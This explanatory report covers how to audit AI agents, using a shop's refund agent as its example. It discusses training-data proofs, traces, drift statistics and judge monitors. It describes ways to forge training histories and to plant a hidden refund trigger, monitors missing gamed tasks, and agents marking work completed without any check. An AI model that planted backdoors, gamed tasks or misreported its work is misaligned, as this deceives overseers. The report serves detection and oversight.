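A digital signature also identifies the signer. The engineer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key approved this exact file. Neither a hash nor a signature shows how the model was trained, so if the engineer signed a model trained on undeclared data, the signature would still be valid.

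### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, tried to provide evidence about the training itself. They were mainly concerned with disputes over stolen models. A thief might have the final weights but would lack the history that led to them. The method works as follows:

1. The trainer saves checkpoints during training, together with the settings and the list of examples in each batch.
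2. A verifier receives this history and chooses some of the steps.
3. For each chosen step, the verifier loads the earlier checkpoint and repeats the training on the same batch.
4. The verifier compares the result with the trainer's next checkpoint.

*PoLO* (2025) states the test as

‖W(t+1) − Θ(W(t), B(t))‖ ≤ ε

where W(t) is the set of weights at step t, B(t) is the batch, Θ is the training procedure and ε is the largest difference the verifier will accept. The tolerance is necessary because hardware can give slightly different results each time.

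A verifier who checks more training steps is more likely to catch a forgery. If a trainer forged 5% of the steps, a verifier who checked 60 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one forged step. If the trainer forged only one step in 1,000, the chance would fall to about 6%.

Jia and colleagues argued that working backwards from the final weights to a believable history would take at least as much computation as training. Other researchers soon found ways to forge histories without doing this, for example by choosing convenient starting weights or by constructing artificial examples that push the weights in a desired direction. Jia and colleagues also considered only cheats who use less computation than honest training requires. A company that wants to hide its training data might be willing to use more.

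### Proof-of-training-data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, addressed that case. Their method makes the starting weights and the order of the examples depend on the data:

seed = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

The trainer joins the training examples and a random number together and uses a hash function to turn them into a seed. That seed generates both the model's starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one example changes the seed and the order, so the trainer can't easily invent another dataset that fits the finished model.

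The verifier recomputes the seed and then looks for signs that the model saw the declared examples when the trainer says it did. Models temporarily memorise what they have just trained on. Choi and colleagues measure this as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-back examples − loss on d

M should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on example d. The verifier can check a small sample of examples for this jump and retrain only the suspicious segments. If the verifier samples 1% of the examples, the new tests use 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any retraining.

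In experiments on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters (individual weights), the tests exposed a training history that joined two separate runs, because the model's memory of earlier examples stopped abruptly at the join. Undeclared data were harder to find. The memorisation test can't detect them because the verifier doesn't know which examples to test. Retraining can detect them, but Choi and colleagues concede that it would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. That could be enough to plant a hidden behaviour, such as approving any refund whose complaint contains a certain phrase. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data don't exist in advance. The verifier also needs access to confidential data and weights.

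### Later proofs about training

One response to the confidentiality problem is the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer first publishes commitments that fix the data and weights without revealing them, and proves that training on the committed data produced the committed weights. Auditors can later ask specific questions about the data or weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also has the trainer commit to the data beforehand, so that nobody can substitute a more acceptable dataset afterwards.

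Such proofs require a lot of computation. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) cites a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to size, a model with 2 billion parameters would need about three minutes for each of its many thousands of updates.

Liu and Sharma's own method adds much less overhead. At every update, their software records fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after. It signs each record and links it to the previous one, then repeats a random sample of the updates to check them. To fingerprint the weights, it multiplies each table of weights by a fixed random matrix and hashes the result. A change that leaves this fingerprint intact has to alter many weights at once, which makes it easier to catch when the software repeats an update. On a model with 2 billion parameters, training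 took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory as it did without the method.

This is a large practical improvement, and the method can be used to check whether a particular example was in the training data. But it has not been shown to work on models the size of the leading commercial ones, and the fast version relies on a disguised program running on the trainer's computer. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't alter or imitate this program, but a trainer with enough skill and motive might be able to.

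A proof of the shop's fine-tuning would also start from someone else's model. Jia and colleagues allow this if the existing weights have a valid proof of their own. Without that proof, the shop could prove only its own fine-tuning, not the original developer's training.

### What customers of a hosted model can see

If the shop rents its model, all of these records belong to the provider. Liu and Sharma compare what outsiders can check under different kinds of release. Someone with the published weights could use their method to verify that a test set was absent from the training data, but a customer who can only send requests and receive answers can't verify even this.

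The customer may not know when the model changes, either. A provider can replace the weights, alter the hidden instructions or adjust the serving software while keeping the same product name. Some providers offer dated versions that they promise not to change, and the shop can request one and log the version name returned with each answer. The shop still has to take the provider's word for that name, because it has no model file to hash.

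The shop can also send the same set of test complaints every day and compare the decisions. A clear shift would be good evidence that something had changed, if the shop had kept its own instructions and data the same. But the shop couldn't tell whether the provider had changed the weights or another part of its system, and the test could miss a change that affected only unusual complaints. To find out which model handled the 480-euro refund, the shop would need the provider's deployment records and a contractual right to see them.

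## What does a trace show of an AI agent's work?

A shop that rents its model still runs the software around it, and that software can record how the agent handled the complaint, the order and the 480-euro refund, usually as a trace. Engineers developed tracing for large online services, where one click can involve dozens of programs and no single program's log covers them all. Google described an early tracing system, Dapper, in 2010, and OpenTelemetry has the same basic design.

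### Spans, parents and identifiers

*Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) lists a span's parts as a start time, an end time, a parent and a set of labelled fields. Each span also has its own identifier, and all spans in a trace share a trace identifier.

The identifiers have to travel with the work. When the agent's refund tool calls the payment service, it adds a line like this to the request:

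```
traceparent: 00-7c1e04b9a2f64d0c8e5b3a9170f2d6e4-b41f9e0a6d2c7358-01
```

The first long string identifies the trace, and the second identifies the span that sent the request. The final 01 means the sender is recording this trace. The payment service copies the trace identifier into its own span and records the sender's span as its parent. Software that collects the spans can then assemble them into a tree, even if they come from different computers.

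A parent link records that one operation started another. It doesn't record which information influenced a step. If the agent looks up an order and then pays a refund, both spans usually have the agent's run as their parent, and no link between them shows that the refund amount came from the order.

### The refund as a trace

Here is a trace of the refund, laid out as in OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

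| No. | Span | Parent | Start | Duration | Tokens in | Tokens out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `invoke_agent support-agent` | none | 14:00:00.00 | 9.05 s | 5,910 | 285 |
| 2 | `chat` | 1 | 14:00:00.05 | 1.90 s | 1,240 | 45 |
| 3 | `execute_tool lookup_order` | 1 | 14:00:01.97 | 0.21 s | | |
| 4 | `chat` | 1 | 14:00:02.20 | 2.10 s | 1,420 | 60 |
| 5 | `execute_tool issue_refund` | 1 | 14:00:04.32 | 0.84 s | | |
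| 6 | `chat` | 1 | 14:00:05.18 | 2.60 s | 1,530 | 160 |
| 7 | `execute_tool send_email` | 1 | 14:00:07.80 | 0.30 s | | |
| 8 | `chat` | 1 | 14:00:08.12 | 0.90 s | 1,720 | 20 |

The first row gives totals, so adding up the whole column would count every token twice. The model calls took 7.5 of the nine seconds, which would help an engineer looking for the cause of a delay. The input grows with each call because the software sends the model the whole conversation again. It grew by 180 tokens between spans 2 and 4. The model wrote 45 of those, so the order lookup probably returned about 135.

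The fifth row comes from a record like this one:

```json
{
  "trace_id": "7c1e04b9a2f64d0c8e5b3a9170f2d6e4",
  "span_id": "b41f9e0a6d2c7358",
  "parent_span_id": "0a93c5d7e18b246f",
  "name": "execute_tool issue_refund",
  "start_time": "2026-11-03T14:00:04.320Z",
  "end_time": "2026-11-03T14:00:05.160Z",
  "attributes": {
    "gen_ai.operation.name": "execute_tool",
    "gen_ai.tool.name": "issue_refund",
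    "gen_ai.tool.type": "function",
    "gen_ai.tool.call.id": "call_8Kd2"
  }
}
```

Under OpenTelemetry's default settings, this trace shows that the agent called the refund tool at four seconds past two. It doesn't show the order number, the amount refunded (480 euros) or who received it.

### What the OpenTelemetry conventions ask for

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI standardise the names of spans and fields so that one vendor's software can read another's records. They also set a requirement level for each field. The levels below come from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, as they stood in April 2026.

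| Information | Level |
|---|---|
| Type of operation | Required |
| Model provider (agent spans) | Required |
| Agent's name and version, conversation identifier | Required when available |
| Type of error | Required if the step ended in an error |
| Model that answered, token counts, reason the model stopped | Recommended |
| Tool's name, tool-call identifier | Recommended |
| Instructions, messages to and from the model | Only if the user opts in |
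| Tool arguments and results, list of available tools | Only if the user opts in |

Some of these fields are weaker evidence than they look. The provider's name is the recording software's best guess, because many companies offer models through the same type of interface. The name of a rented model is the provider's unverified claim. The list of available tools is optional, so a default trace shows which tools the agent used but not which others it could have used.

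OpenTelemetry leaves out prompts, outputs and tool arguments by default because they are often large and may contain personal data. An organisation that wants them can store them in the spans, which suits test systems, or store them separately and record only a reference in the span. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for production systems with sensitive data or large volumes, because the organisation can then let engineers see the timings but not customers' messages.

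The two stores can fail to match. Recording software that supports uploads is supposed to send the text to storage whether or not it keeps the span, so a shop that keeps one trace in ten could have the full text of a complaint but no trace pointing to it. The software may also shorten long messages, so even a shop that opted in should check that its records are complete.

OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions are still changing. Version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and later versions added spans for document retrieval and whole workflows, according to the database company Greptime (2026). Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reported that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026. Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) found that the repository still marked them as "Development" in August and had made no official release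 by the 21st.

Software that used version 1.36 or earlier should keep its old field names unless the user changes a setting, so two services in the same organization may use different names for the same thing.

Support for the standard also varies. In May 2026, OpenTelemetry listed three coding assistants that export its data. VS Code Copilot exported full traces. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex exported measurements and log events, and Claude Code's traces were still in testing. A log event can show that a tool call happened, but without parent links an investigator has to work out which request the call belonged to.

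### Recording in the application, at a proxy or in the operating system

Software can record the agent's work from inside the application, from a proxy that passes on its network traffic, or from the operating system underneath it.

AgentTrace works inside the application. AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, describe a Python package that replaces each of the agent's public functions with a wrapper. The wrapper does four things:

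1. It records the function's name, a summary of its inputs and the time.
2. It runs the original function.
3. It records the duration and a summary of the result, or the error if the function failed.
4. It passes the result or the error on, so that the agent behaves as before.

AgentTrace calls these records "operational". It also keeps "contextual" records of database queries, file access and web requests, and "cognitive" records of the model's prompts, answers and reasoning text. AlSayyad and colleagues say the package adds little delay, but they report no measurements.

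Wrapping is partly a workaround for agent frameworks that didn't record their own steps. Some frameworks, including Pydantic AI and Microsoft Agent Framework, now produce OpenTelemetry spans directly, so their makers can update the recording code when the framework changes.

A proxy sits between the agent and the outside world and can record each prompt sent to the model and each request to the payment service. It needs no changes to the agent's code. Steinder and Franke note that ordinary proxies treat prompts like any other traffic, so a proxy for agents has to be built to interpret them.

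Recorders in the operating system often use eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the system's core. On 30 October, OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0 of its eBPF recorder, which works with running Linux programs without changes to their source code. AgentSight, a research tool that AlSayyad and colleagues discuss, matches a model's prompts with operating-system events that occur around the same time.

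| Position | What it can record about the refund | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The agent's name, each model call and tool call, any reasoning text the model returned | Steps in code that nobody has set up for recording, such as a script the agent starts |
| Proxy | The prompt sent to the model and the amount sent to the payment service | Functions that run inside the agent's own program, and traffic that takes another route |
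| Operating system | The program that connected to the payment service, and the files it opened | The task the agent was working on, and often the contents of encrypted traffic |

For the refund, the application is the most useful place to record, because only a record made there identifies which agent was acting and for which complaint. A second recorder elsewhere, such as in the operating system, is still worth having. If it shows a connection to the payment service when the application recorded no tool call, the agent or something else in the program reached the service by an unrecorded route.

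### LangSmith, Langfuse and Phoenix

Developers usually read traces in a dedicated product. LangSmith comes from the company behind the LangChain agent framework, Langfuse is open source, and Phoenix comes from Arize AI. All three show a request as a tree of steps that a developer can open one by one. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, describe them as recording model calls, prompts, response times and token costs. Naik and colleagues put more emphasis on the tools' evaluation features, such as using a second language model to grade answers or checking replies for personal data.

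Tracing tools use different terms. LangSmith calls a span a "run", which is unrelated to a training run, and Langfuse calls it an "observation". Differences in field names cause more trouble. *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026) examined how a range of recording tools follow the OpenTelemetry conventions. It reported that in May 2026, Langfuse's and Phoenix's tools used their own field names by default, and their adapters removed the standard names from data that already had them. Groves works for Datadog, which sells a competing product, and the tools may have changed since then, but a team can test the claim by looking at a few raw spans.

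Wrong names seldom cause a visible error. If a dashboard queries token counts under one name and the agent records them under another, the dashboard shows zero. Groves also found a tool that stored tool calls as fields of the parent span instead of giving each call its own span. A search for refund spans would then find nothing, even if the agent had paid many refunds.

A trace can also show one step twice, because a wrapper may record a step that the framework has already recorded. Two `issue_refund` spans could therefore mean that the agent issued two refunds or that two pieces of software recorded the same one. If both spans have the same tool-call identifier, double recording is more likely. The payment service's records would show how many refunds were made.

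### Where traces break

A trace continues only as long as each program passes the identifiers on. If the payment service belongs to another company and ignores them, the shop's trace ends with the outgoing request. Groves warns that a single layer that does not follow the conventions can break a whole agent trace.

Traces often break when one agent hands a task to another. The agents in *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* send each other tasks over A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, but don't yet include the trace identifier, so anyone following a request has to join the agents' separate logs. Honeycomb, a tracing company, advises that the agent handing over the task record the `invoke_agent` span and that the receiving agent record its own model and tool calls under its own name. The handover then appears as a step in the trace.

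Some handovers between agent sessions take too long for any trace to capture. Khan and K S studied 45 real coding-agent sessions from April to October 2026, containing 20,577 tool executions. They found 24 pairs of sessions where one reused files from the other, and the median gap between producing a file and reusing it was 8.8 days. A rule that linked sessions less than ten minutes apart found only six of the pairs. Matching the files found all 24, but this isn't an independent test, because they had identified the pairs by the same matching.

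The shop could have a similar problem if its agent writes a note about a customer and uses it when the customer returns the following week. The two conversations would have separate traces, and only the note would connect them.

Old records may also be gone by the time someone needs them. Dey and Viradecha (*Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*, 2026) tested Agentverse, an agent-hosting platform, in early 2026. Customers could fetch recent log entries but not search them, and the platform kept only a rolling window of logs.

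### Successful steps and wrong results

Steinder and Franke point out that a status code of 200, which web services use to report success, is no evidence that an agent's answer is correct. A span can also show no error when a refund never happened. Suppose the payment service refuses the refund and the tool passes the message "refund declined" back to the model as an ordinary result. The tool has worked as its programmer intended, so the span has no error type. If the shop doesn't store tool results, the trace doesn't distinguish this refusal from a completed refund.

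A log that records only the start of an action, not its completion, can also make failed actions look finished. In the sessions Khan and K S studied, 40 of 3,548 requested file changes (about 1%) never succeeded, and a tool that recorded only the starts would have shown all 40 as done. That rate is small for file edits but could be serious for payments.

The agent's own report of success is even weaker evidence. Khan and K S looked at 322 to-do items that agents had marked as completed after editing code. For 186 of them (57.8%), no test or other check had run between the edit and the "completed" mark. The work may have been right, but nobody could tell from the log. The figure depends on a program that sorted commands into checks and other actions. The program was right in most but not all of the cases that people reviewed.

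### Failures that begin many steps earlier

Steinder and Franke give the example of an agent that reads an outdated memory record at step 3 and fails at step 18 as a result. They call this "temporal displacement". In the shop, the agent might read a saved note that customers have 60 days to return goods, although the shop has since cut the limit to 30. It then checks the order, answers a question about delivery, compares two products and pays a refund on day 45. The refund span and the spans just before it look normal.

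To find the cause, an investigator would need to know which note the agent read, when someone last updated it and whether it affected the refund. A trace with full content could show the note's text, but Steinder and Franke observe that OpenTelemetry spans don't record how fresh a memory is or which information led to a decision. They propose that future platforms trace each output back through the model's reasoning, the tool calls and the memories it used, and record the age of each memory. Their paper does not test this proposal.

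Repeating the request is less reliable for investigating an agent than for investigating an ordinary program, because a model given the same inputs may take different steps. An agent that refuses the refund on the second attempt doesn't prove the first trace wrong. Repeating the request many times can show how often the error occurs, provided the shop has kept the old note and policy. Steinder and Franke describe what to observe as an unsolved problem, because a single model call is too small a unit, a full record of every step is expensive, and repeated runs are seldom available for a system in use.

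### Session logs and secrets

Many agents, especially coding assistants, also keep their own session log with the full conversation and every command. These logs often contain what a default trace leaves out. But each vendor has its own format, and Khan and K S warn that vendors change the formats without notice. A program that reads the logs may then skip entries or misread them. In their design, the program labels a format "unknown" if it doesn't recognise it, instead of guessing.

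Session logs can also leak passwords and access keys. Khan and K S found strings that looked like credentials in 1,326 records, spread over 16 of the 45 sessions. Of these, 208 were strong matches for known types of access token, but they contained only five different tokens, so a few secrets had been copied into many places. Ordinary traces can leak secrets too once someone turns on content recording. AgentTrace, for instance, records the headers of web requests, where programs commonly put access keys.

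Khan and K S's own tool avoids the problem by leaving out all messages, commands and tool output, and a search of its records found no credentials. But an investigator can't read the refund amount there either. A shop that needs the amount could record that one field and leave out the rest of the conversation, including customers' complaints. Its investigators could then answer more questions about payments than they could with the default trace.

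### Reasoning text

Many models write out some reasoning before they act. AgentTrace finds this text by the markers around it, stores it as a cognitive record and passes the rest of the answer to the agent. The model produces its reasoning text in the same way as it produces the email to the customer, through calculations in its weights that the trace does not record. AlSayyad and colleagues therefore overstate what these records contain when they describe them as capturing the agent's "internal deliberations".

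The text can still affect what happens next, because the model reads it before choosing an action. If the trace contains "The headphones are faulty and the policy allows a full refund", that sentence probably made the refund more likely. But the customer's angry tone could also have mattered without the model mentioning it. The shop can test this by running the agent several times on the original complaint and on a calm version with the same facts. If the agent approves the angry version more often and gives the same reason each time, its stated reason is incomplete.

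A trace may also contain no reasoning text even though the model produced some. Some providers return only a summary of the reasoning or hide it completely, and AgentTrace records none if it finds no markers. Version 1.41 of the OpenTelemetry conventions added a count of reasoning tokens, so a trace can show that the model wrote 900 tokens of reasoning before the refund without including the text.

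## How do monitors detect that a system is behaving badly?

A shop that handles thousands of complaints a month can't ask someone to read every trace, so it needs software to pick out the cases or weeks that a person should review. Statistical monitors compare figures for many cases, such as order values or approval rates, with the same figures from an earlier period. Model-based monitors use a second language model, often called a judge, to read individual outputs, traces or written reasoning.

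### Drift in inputs and drift in correct answers

Statistical monitors mostly look for drift. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of monitoring research, defines the main kinds in terms of probabilities, where X stands for the inputs and Y for the correct answer:

- Feature drift is a change in the inputs: P_old(X) ≠ P_new(X).
- Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers: P_old(Y | X) ≠ P_new(Y | X).

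If customers buy more expensive goods before Christmas, that is feature drift. If the shop cuts its return limit from 60 days to 30, that is concept drift, because the same request now has a different right answer. Faults in the data can look like drift. An engineer who changes a price field from euros to cents will set off a feature-drift alarm even though customers are behaving as usual.

### The population stability index

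A common measure of feature drift is the population stability index (PSI), which banks use to check their credit-scoring models. A bank may have to wait a year to learn whether its new borrowers repay. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) explains that the index gives an earlier indication of whether those borrowers still resemble the people whose data was used to build the model.

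To calculate it, an analyst divides the values of an input into bins. For each bin, e is the share of cases expected from the earlier data and a is the actual share in the new data:

PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a / e)

Here is the calculation for the value of the orders that customers complain about.

| Order value | Expected share (e) | Actual share (a) | (a − e) ln(a / e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 euros | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.022 |
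| 50 to 200 euros | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Over 200 euros | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.041 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.063 |

A rise in one bin can't cancel a fall in another, because (a − e) and ln(a / e) always have the same sign. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 indicates little change and a PSI above 0.25 indicates substantial change. The shop would therefore get no alarm, even though the share of expensive orders has grown by half.

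Du Pisanie and colleagues note that such thresholds are hard to justify statistically, partly because they ignore the number of cases. Even if nothing has changed, chance alone produces an average PSI of about (k − 1)/m, where k is the number of bins and m is the number of new cases. With ten bins and 100 complaints, that is 0.09, just below the lower threshold.

Significance tests, by contrast, can flag changes too small to matter when the sample is large. With three bins and a million cases, a PSI of 0.00001 would be statistically significant but require no action. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) cites a study of supply-chain models in which every such test gave a highly significant result, but none of the changes mattered in practice.

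### An index of zero and an accuracy of 50%

Suppose 30% of refund requests arrive within 30 days of delivery, half arrive after 31 to 60 days, and 20% arrive later. Under the 60-day limit, the agent correctly approves the first two groups and refuses the third. The shop then cuts the limit to 30 days, but the agent keeps following the old rule.

Requests arrive in the same proportions as before, so a equals e in every bin and the PSI is zero. The agent still approves 80% of them, so its outputs also look normal. But it is now wrong about every request in the largest group, and its accuracy has fallen from 100% to 50%.

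Solozobov reproduced this on records of 1.37 million loans covering 11 years. Four monitors tracked the borrowers' characteristics, the model's scores and two measures of its confidence. Altering the borrowers' characteristics raised the PSI for those inputs by as much as 1.84, but altering only the outcomes changed none of the four monitors' readings. None of the monitors uses the outcomes, so this result was logically inevitable and would hold for any monitor of this type.

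Real changes are usually less pure, but monitors can miss them too. In a simulation reported in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a classifier's precision (the share of its positive predictions that are right) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and no drift monitor reliably signalled the change. The monitors tested 22 inputs at each step and gave occasional alerts even before the drift began, so an operator would have had little reason to trust a later alert.

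Averages can also hide a failure that affects only a few cases. If 2% of complaints are in Portuguese and the agent mishandles all of them, overall accuracy falls by at most two percentage points. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* therefore recommends monitoring subgroups separately. This requires more comparisons, which produce more false alarms.

### Estimating accuracy before the correct answers arrive

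Monitors can measure accuracy directly by comparing a system's decisions with the correct answers, called labels, but labels often arrive late. According to Solozobov, a company may wait 30 to 180 days to learn whether a payment was fraudulent, and a lender 12 to 36 months to learn whether a borrower repaid. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, a detector that used labels gave an alert soon after precision fell when the labels arrived immediately. With a week's delay it lagged by several steps, and with the delays typical of mental-health outcomes it gave no alert before the simulation ended.

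The shop may get some labels when its warehouse inspects returned goods. It will get few for the refunds the agent refused, because those customers may keep the goods and shop elsewhere.

If recent cases have no labels, the shop can estimate the agent's current accuracy from older, labeled cases. Suppose the agent used to be right on 95% of cheap orders, 90% of medium ones and 70% of expensive ones. With the old mix of orders in the table above, its overall accuracy was 88.5%. With the new mix, it should be 0.4 × 95% + 0.3 × 90% + 0.3 × 70% = 86%. This assumes that the agent is still as accurate within each group as before.

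Another approach uses the model's own confidence. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a simple version:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled cases, for example 91% on the shop's 1,000 held-back tickets.
2. Find the confidence level that 91% of those cases exceed.
3. Count how many new cases exceed the same level. If 84% do, the estimated accuracy is 84%.

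In their experiments, this was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. But they proved that no method can work for every kind of change. Estimating accuracy from the inputs alone requires an assumption that fixes how inputs relate to correct answers. One assumption is that this relation has stayed the same (covariate shift). Another is that the mix of correct answers has changed but the cases with each answer look the same as before (label shift), as when a bad batch of headphones raises the share of justified complaints. The two assumptions can lead to different estimates from the same inputs, and the unlabelled data can't show which one holds.

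Models are also often too confident about common answers and not confident enough about rare ones. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) therefore adjust the confidence for each answer separately. In three image-classification tasks with 197 kinds of change, this reduced the average error of the accuracy estimates from 6.64 to 5.81 percentage points, and from 4.45 to 2.93 for the variant that improved most. When the new images came only from the two rarest classes, the estimates were still off by 21.7 points, down from 27.0.

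*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement between models instead. If several models did equally well on old cases but now give different answers, some of them must be wrong. The method is meant not to raise an alarm when a change is harmless, and it was tested on hospital data as well as standard benchmarks. It can't help with the new return limit, though, because models trained under the old limit would all give the same wrong answer.

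The best protection against concept drift is having people label a small random sample of recent cases. If they check 200 refund decisions and find 180 correct, the estimated accuracy is 90%, give or take about four points. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) discusses ways to combine such a sample with many unlabelled cases. For example, if the confidence estimate is six points too high on the sample, the shop can subtract six points from its estimate for the whole month.

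### Judges that read outputs and traces

These estimates suit models that choose from a fixed list of answers. An agent that writes emails and calls tools can fail in more ways than a list can cover, so organisations give a judge the agent's work and a rubric of what to look for. The judge can assess only what the trace contains, and a default trace doesn't include the amount of a refund.

Researchers usually test a judge by how often it agrees with people. Raw agreement can be misleading if almost every case is fine, so they often report Cohen's kappa:

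κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) had two people look for defects in 80 conversations. The two reviewers agreed on 90% of the conversations but would have agreed on 74% by chance, so κ was only about 0.6. One found 15 defects and the other found nine, so human labels are incomplete too.

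Judges can agree closely with people on precise questions. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a judge matched a person on 96% of 941 decisions about an agent's work, with a κ of about 0.90. It disagreed with the person about as often as with a second run of itself. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports strong agreement between judges and people on whether a coding agent had read certain files, damaged its environment or used excessive resources. The judges struggled to tell whether the agent had followed its instructions, because that required tracking its actions through a long log.

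Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in an ordering system for a coffee brand in Singapore, which takes food and drink orders much as the shop's agent does. A program generated test conversations of five to nine customer messages, and people reviewed the transcripts. In one batch of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and the automatic check that could mark a conversation as failed caught none of them. In another batch, it caught two of nine recurring problems.

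Many of the defects involved several messages. In one test, the customer asked what was in the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy and then told the agent to confirm the order anyway. A judge has to compare the allergy with the items already in the cart to detect the danger, so one that reads only the agent's last reply may miss it.

But the judge detected more than these results suggest. In a set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of the notes concerned the cart or the confirmation step. Its rubric covered only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of these under "brand voice". The automatic check did not use the rubric anyway, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The zero therefore reflects how engineers connected the check rather than what the judge could detect. The tests also included an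 unusually large share of difficult conversations, so live traffic might give a better result.

### Misses and false alarms

In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the share of bad cases that a monitor passes (the miss rate) and the share of good cases that it flags (the false-alarm rate). They tested 22 models on 3,010 examples, half of them bad. The bad examples included insecure code, answers swayed by a misleading hint, and attempts to score well on a task without doing it.

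Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Models with fewer misses tended to raise more false alarms, though the correlation was moderate (−0.54). Asking a monitor to quote evidence helped it find open safety violations but also made it flag more harmless answers. Yang and colleagues mostly chose inexpensive models because a monitor may have to read everything another model writes. The strongest current models may therefore do better.

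Training a monitor on known problems didn't prepare it for new ones. Training one small model on insecure code cut its miss rate on that problem from 59% to zero, but raised its miss rate on coding examples in which a model had gamed its task from 49% to 86%. After training on all the categories together, it still missed 70% of the gamed tasks.

A monitor can also correctly flag a trace as harmful but misidentify where the harm occurs. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tested monitors on harmful tasks split into smaller steps. Monitors that focused on the agent's actions could separate harmful traces from harmless ones, but they placed their first flag within the harmful stretch in only 33–50% of the harmful traces. They also flagged refusals, so such a monitor might report the shop's agent for correctly turning down a fraudulent complaint.

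A judge's error rates measured on one agent may not apply to another, because one agent's traces may be harder to read. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) therefore recommends that people regularly check a random sample of the judge's decisions, and that evaluators report a range when they can't justify a single figure. The protocol has not yet been tried with working judges on real agents.

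### Why most alerts about rare problems are false

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alerts when the problem is rare. Suppose one run in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor catches 90% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones. In a million runs, it would flag 90 of the 100 bad runs and 9,999 normal ones, so only about 0.9% of its alerts would be correct.

| | Bad runs | Normal runs | Total |
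|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alerts, or 0.9%, are correct. Checking all the alerts at five minutes each would take about 840 hours. On a benchmark like AutoMonitor-Bench, where half the examples are bad, 99% of the same monitor's alerts would be correct. A buyer who sees only the benchmark result could badly underestimate the time needed to review alerts.

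The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009% for half the alerts to be true. Rechecking the flagged runs with a second monitor that has the same error rates would leave 81 true alerts and about 100 false ones, but only if the two monitors make different mistakes. If both misread sarcasm in complaints, the second will repeat many of the first's errors. The shop could also restrict monitoring to riskier runs, such as refunds above 200 euros. If one in 100 of those is bad, nearly half the alerts will be true, but the monitor will miss every problem with smaller refunds.

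It is also hard to find out how many bad runs a monitor misses. In the example, a person who read 1,000 unflagged runs would have about a 1% chance of finding any of the ten bad runs that the monitor missed. The shop can learn more by inserting runs it knows are bad and counting how many the monitor catches, as long as the inserted runs resemble real bad ones.

If the error rates are known, the Rogan–Gladen formula from medical screening estimates the true share of bad runs:

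true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of bad runs that the monitor catches, and specificity is the share of good runs that it passes. If a monitor with a sensitivity of 0.2 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 10% of runs, the estimated share of bad runs is 0.05 / 0.15, or 33%. Zhang and colleagues point out that the formula is useless if the monitor flags nothing, as in their batch with 23 defects. The estimate is then zero or less, whatever the true rate.

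### How developers monitor their own services

A model's developer has far more traffic to watch than a shop, and much of it is private. Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues at the company described in 2024, is designed to show patterns of use without staff reading individual conversations. A model summarises features of each conversation, such as the user's request. Clio then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group, leaving out personal details. Clio discards groups that are too small and arranges the rest in a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

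Clio can therefore reveal a use that nobody thought to look for, whereas a judge needs a rubric. For example, an analyst might notice a large group of nearly identical requests to write complaints about faulty headphones, which could be a sign of organised refund fraud. A single fraudster's requests would probably form too small a group to show up.

Rao and colleagues list several limits that Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge. Clio can't establish what a user intended, so the headphone complaints might come from customers with a real grievance. The patterns it finds may not apply to other companies' systems, and chat data don't show what happens after a conversation ends. The grouping that protects users' privacy also removes details an investigator might want.

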